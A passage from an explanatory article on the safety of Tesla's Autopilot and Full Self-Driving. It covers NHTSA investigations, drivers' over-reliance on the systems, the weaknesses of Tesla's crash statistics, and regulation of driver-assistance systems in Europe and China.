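Nine crashes is few among millions of cars, and people also crash in fog without automation. But NHTSA suspects the true number is higher, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented such crashes from being identified consistently. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due by August 12, 2026, and the investigation appears to still be open.

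### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The other inquiry concerns how Full Self-Driving behaves when visibility is good. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which cites 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car ran a red light at a junction and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars crossing double yellow lines or trying to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs.

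As at Mountain View, the driver has to notice and correct the car's wrong action. How easy that is depends on the manoeuvre. Some of the cars had stopped at the red light and then set off again. If a car pulls away at 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car moves a little over 2 metres before braking and can stop within another metre. Someone watching the light with a foot near the brake should be able to do this, so these crashes suggest that the driver was not watching or assumed that the car had detected the signal correctly. A sudden swerve into an oncoming lane can leave even an attentive driver too little time to react.

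NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning or time to supervise the car safely. If they did not, blaming a crash on over-reliance would be unfair to the driver.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2025) asked Tesla for more information. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for some answers to February 23, after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. As with the visibility inquiry, NHTSA does not seem to have announced an outcome.

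### What Tesla tells drivers about looking away

Tesla's written instructions require the driver to watch the road, and the Model Y manual forbids handheld devices while Autopilot is on (Fortune, 2025). But in November 2025 Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla would let drivers text within a month or two. When a user asked him in December whether the latest version allowed it, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Electrek). Texting while driving is illegal in almost every US state.

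NHTSA included that reply in a list of 15 public statements about Full Self-Driving and asked Tesla whether each one implied more automation than the system has. The list also included Musk's endorsement of a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and says he could probably take a nap. The agency also asked Tesla to list every activity it considers acceptable at the wheel. Tesla's manual and its chief executive currently give different accounts of what the company permits, and a published answer would settle the question.

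*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla drivers asleep or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted in 2026. Owners had fooled the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. People who prop a doll's head in front of a camera know that the car requires them to watch the road, and have decided that they don't need to. One owner who sleeps at the wheel explained, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". The videos can't show how common such behavior is, but his explanation is what the research on complacency would predict.

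*House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi demanded that NHTSA ensure that manufacturers have safeguards against foreseeable misuse. He objected in particular to a prompt that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". Supervising FSD requires alertness, and the prompt recommends it to drivers just after the car detects that they are becoming less alert, although a tired driver may well be safer with the system on than without it.

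Tesla's advertising to older people raises a similar problem. In July 2026 the company posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses Full Self-Driving to visit her family. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes a lawyer who objects that people with slow reactions or bad eyesight make a poor backup for the software. But many of them would otherwise drive unaided with the same slow reactions. Nobody can say which is safer without knowing how often the system needs the driver to take over and how often such drivers do so successfully.

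### Whether the systems save lives anyway

The best defence of these systems is that they could prevent more crashes than over-reliance causes. Tesla's safety report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, and one per 702,000 miles for the average American car. Tesla also advertises Full Self-Driving as "7x safer" than human drivers, measured against an estimated US average (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

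These ratios depend heavily on what counts as a crash. NHTSA notes that Tesla usually counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make a car of average safety look 5.6 times safer than it is (1 ÷ 0.18). Whether Tesla's ratios contain this error depends on how it estimated the average.

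The type of road also affects crash-rate comparisons, because Autopilot is mainly for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on highways and three on other roads, and automation changes neither rate. If drivers cover 90 percent of their automated miles on highways but only 30 percent of all their miles, they will have 1.2 crashes per million miles with automation and 2.4 overall. Automation would appear to halve the crash rate even though it had no effect.

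This objection applies less to Full Self-Driving, which also drives in cities, but drivers still choose when to use it and can switch it off when the road gets difficult. The average car in America is also older than a typical Tesla and less likely to have emergency braking, which doesn't depend on Level 2 automation. A fair test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off.

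Such crash figures can vary widely. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles in Austin, which Fortune put at about eight times the average American rate. That comparison is no more reliable than Tesla's, because it covers a small fleet in one city and probably counts minor crashes that Tesla's statistics leave out.

In 2024, IIHS (the insurers' institute that ran the Volvo and Tesla trials) and a sister organisation published analyses of crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduced crashes beyond what the cars' other safety features achieved. The studies did not cover Teslas, and such records generally don't show whether a system was on when a crash happened. The studies could therefore have missed a modest benefit or harm, but they were unlikely to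 miss a sevenfold improvement from partial automation in general.

Comparing Tesla with other carmakers is just as unreliable. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. Tesla has filed about 85 percent of these reports, partly because its cars transmit crash data automatically. Most of its competitors learn of a crash only when a customer complains or makes a claim, so their systems may be involved in more crashes than the companies report.

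Tesla's crash reporting also has gaps. A car sends nothing if it has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not known about. The public sees even less than NHTSA because the published records are redacted. In November 2026 those records included three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on, but Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from them.

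NHTSA also investigates selected crashes individually. It had opened 46 such inquiries into Tesla's systems in a decade, more than a dozen of them into fatal crashes, according to the Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). That total counts suspected failures of automation and includes the Katy crash, in which the driver had overridden the system.

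None of this shows that Tesla's systems make driving more dangerous. No one has proven that they save lives either, and NHTSA's objection would still apply if they did, because a system can prevent more crashes than it causes and still have a defect that its maker could fix.

### Ratings, and the rules in Europe and China

The American recall strengthened the safeguards of one company's system after years of crashes. IIHS has tried to get the whole industry to improve its safeguards by publishing ratings. In March 2024 it rated 14 systems on whether they monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate their warnings, slow the car if the driver doesn't respond, and prevent use when emergency braking is off. Only one, from Lexus, earned an "acceptable" rating. Two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor", including Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise. IIHS tested Tesla software from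 before the recall.

Ratings of this kind reward a carmaker for features that should keep drivers attentive, but they don't measure whether drivers crash less. Such features don't always prevent crashes, since the Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia both had cameras that tracked the driver's gaze.

In Europe, Tesla needed approval before it could sell Full Self-Driving. UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for Level 2 systems, including driver monitoring. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system under this regulation in April 2026, after 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. By September, five other EU countries had accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. Popa reports that the assessment behind the certificate is confidential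 at Tesla's request.

The quiz should help people who misunderstand the system. But some of Volvo's test drivers crashed even after half an hour of training, and a quiz can't prevent a habit that develops over months.

Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and by October 2026 Tesla was selling the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". In the United States, Tesla still uses the old name, with "(Supervised)" added. The ministry and Tesla also agreed that the car should exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 percent, and Germany will support that position in talks on EU-wide approval. Lambert writes that the version approved in the Netherlands could exceed the limit by up to 50 percent. The lower cap may matter more than the name, because it gives a driver who looks up late more time to react and makes any crash less severe, whatever the driver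 believed about the system.

China tightened its rules after a crash on March 29, 2025, in which three people died in a Xiaomi SU7. According to Xiaomi's published data, the car was steering itself along an expressway at 116 km/h (72 mph) when it reached roadworks that had closed its lane. It sounded a warning and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning.

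The car warned of the obstacle and the driver responded, so this was not the usual kind of omission error, but the warning came too late to rely on. From 116 km/h, a car braking hard needs about 65 metres to stop, roughly the distance it covers in two seconds. A driver who waited for the car's warning had almost no chance of stopping in time, though one watching the road might have seen the roadworks earlier.

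The following month China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for these systems and to stop testing unfinished features on their customers. In September 2025 it published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in 2027, that would require cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The advertising and monitoring rules are aimed at drivers' beliefs and behaviour, but the Xiaomi driver also needed a car that could recognise closed lanes from further away.
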